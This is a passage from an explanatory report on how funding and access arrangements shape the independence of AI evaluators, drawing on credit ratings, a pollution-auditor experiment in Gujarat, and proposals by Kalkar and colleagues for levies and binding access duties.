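Legal protection helps most in an open dispute. Money can influence a report long before any dispute, when an evaluator decides which result to recheck or how strongly to word a conclusion. The common funding arrangements each leave evaluators under different pressures.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Where the money comes from | Main pressure that remains |
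|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Developer | Developer | Winning the next contract |
| Refusal of payment | Developer, by granting access | Donors, sometimes with free computing from the developer | Keeping access |
| Philanthropic grant | Funder, with access still up to the developer | Foundation or donor | Winning the next grant, and keeping access |
| Pooled levy | Developer, unless the rules say otherwise | All developers | Developers shopping for lenient evaluators |
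| Assignment by a third party | Regulator or fund administrator | Developer or a common fund | Pleasing whoever assigns the work |

Direct payment is quick and makes the company that creates a risk pay to examine it. Kalkar and colleagues compare it with the credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another, so an agency that rated strictly would lose business. If AI developers can choose their evaluators, the whole field has the same incentive to be lenient, even if every evaluator means to be honest.

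Evaluators funded by philanthropy do not depend on the developer's money, but donors have opinions too. A foundation worried about catastrophe may prefer evaluators who share that worry, and a field that depends on a few such donors could overlook other harms. However, a donor usually has less stake in a particular result than the developer does, and normally cannot edit the report.

A levy would collect money from developers without letting each one pay its own evaluator. American companies already pay compulsory fees that fund the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's review of their products. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which a separate administrator would collect the fees, choose a qualified evaluator and pay it. Developers would pay more for larger and more complex assessments. Part of the money would go into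 a protected reserve for repeating disputed tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve would help an evaluator whose result the developer called a mistake, since a second team could check it.

The researchers also describe voluntary protections. Meta set up a trust with $130 million over six years for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on removing posts. Meta cannot take the money back, and separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends. But the board will eventually need more money, and Meta decides whether to provide it. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US government and vehicle manufacturers. It keeps the committee that oversees research separate from the one that reviews the results. Funders with opposing interests may restrain each other, though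 either could leave.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors become more honest when the companies they inspect no longer choose and pay them. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants picked their own auditors and negotiated the fees.

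Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. They left about half under the old system and changed the rules for the rest at random. For the plants under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- A separate team returned to some plants and repeated the measurements.
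- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeated measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

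Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports apparently made plants expect the regulator to act. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The experiment is good evidence that changing the whole arrangement can work, because the plants that got the new rules were chosen at random, but it cannot show how much each change contributed. Assigning auditors to plants at random might do little without repeated measurements, since an auditor could still save effort by inventing a reading. A levy that collected money centrally but let developers choose their evaluators would copy only part of what Duflo and colleagues tested.

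A smoke inspector can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI evaluators often disagree about how to measure whether a model is deceptive, and no law sets an acceptable rate of deception. There are also far fewer AI evaluators to assign, so a developer might be assigned one with little experience of the risk in question, or one that had recently worked for a competitor. Random selection from a short list of suitable evaluators would be more practical than random selection from all of them.

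### Money without access

Plants in Gujarat needed an audit to satisfy the regulator, so the auditors did not have to persuade them to grant access, and they took their measurements at a known chimney. Even with plenty of independent money, an AI evaluator can get an unreleased model's training records only from the developer.

Suppose a levy gives an evaluator $10 million a year, and the evaluator publishes a harsh report about a developer. The developer cannot cut this funding, but it can reduce access to its next model from 20 days to four, take weeks to answer questions, or admit a different team. The evaluator would have the staff for a better assessment but less access to the model. METR faces this pressure even though it refuses payment.

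Only a duty to provide access can remove it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down, before testing, what evidence they need and why, and that an oversight body check that the request is proportionate. A developer that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. They take the idea partly from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from large online platforms and lets the platforms propose other ways to meet the request.

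Such a duty needs a penalty for withholding evidence that is worse for the developer than the finding the evidence would support. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, and would make that conclusion public. A developer would then have little to gain by hiding a record, but only if its customers, insurers or regulators treated "could not be assessed" as a failure rather than a technicality.
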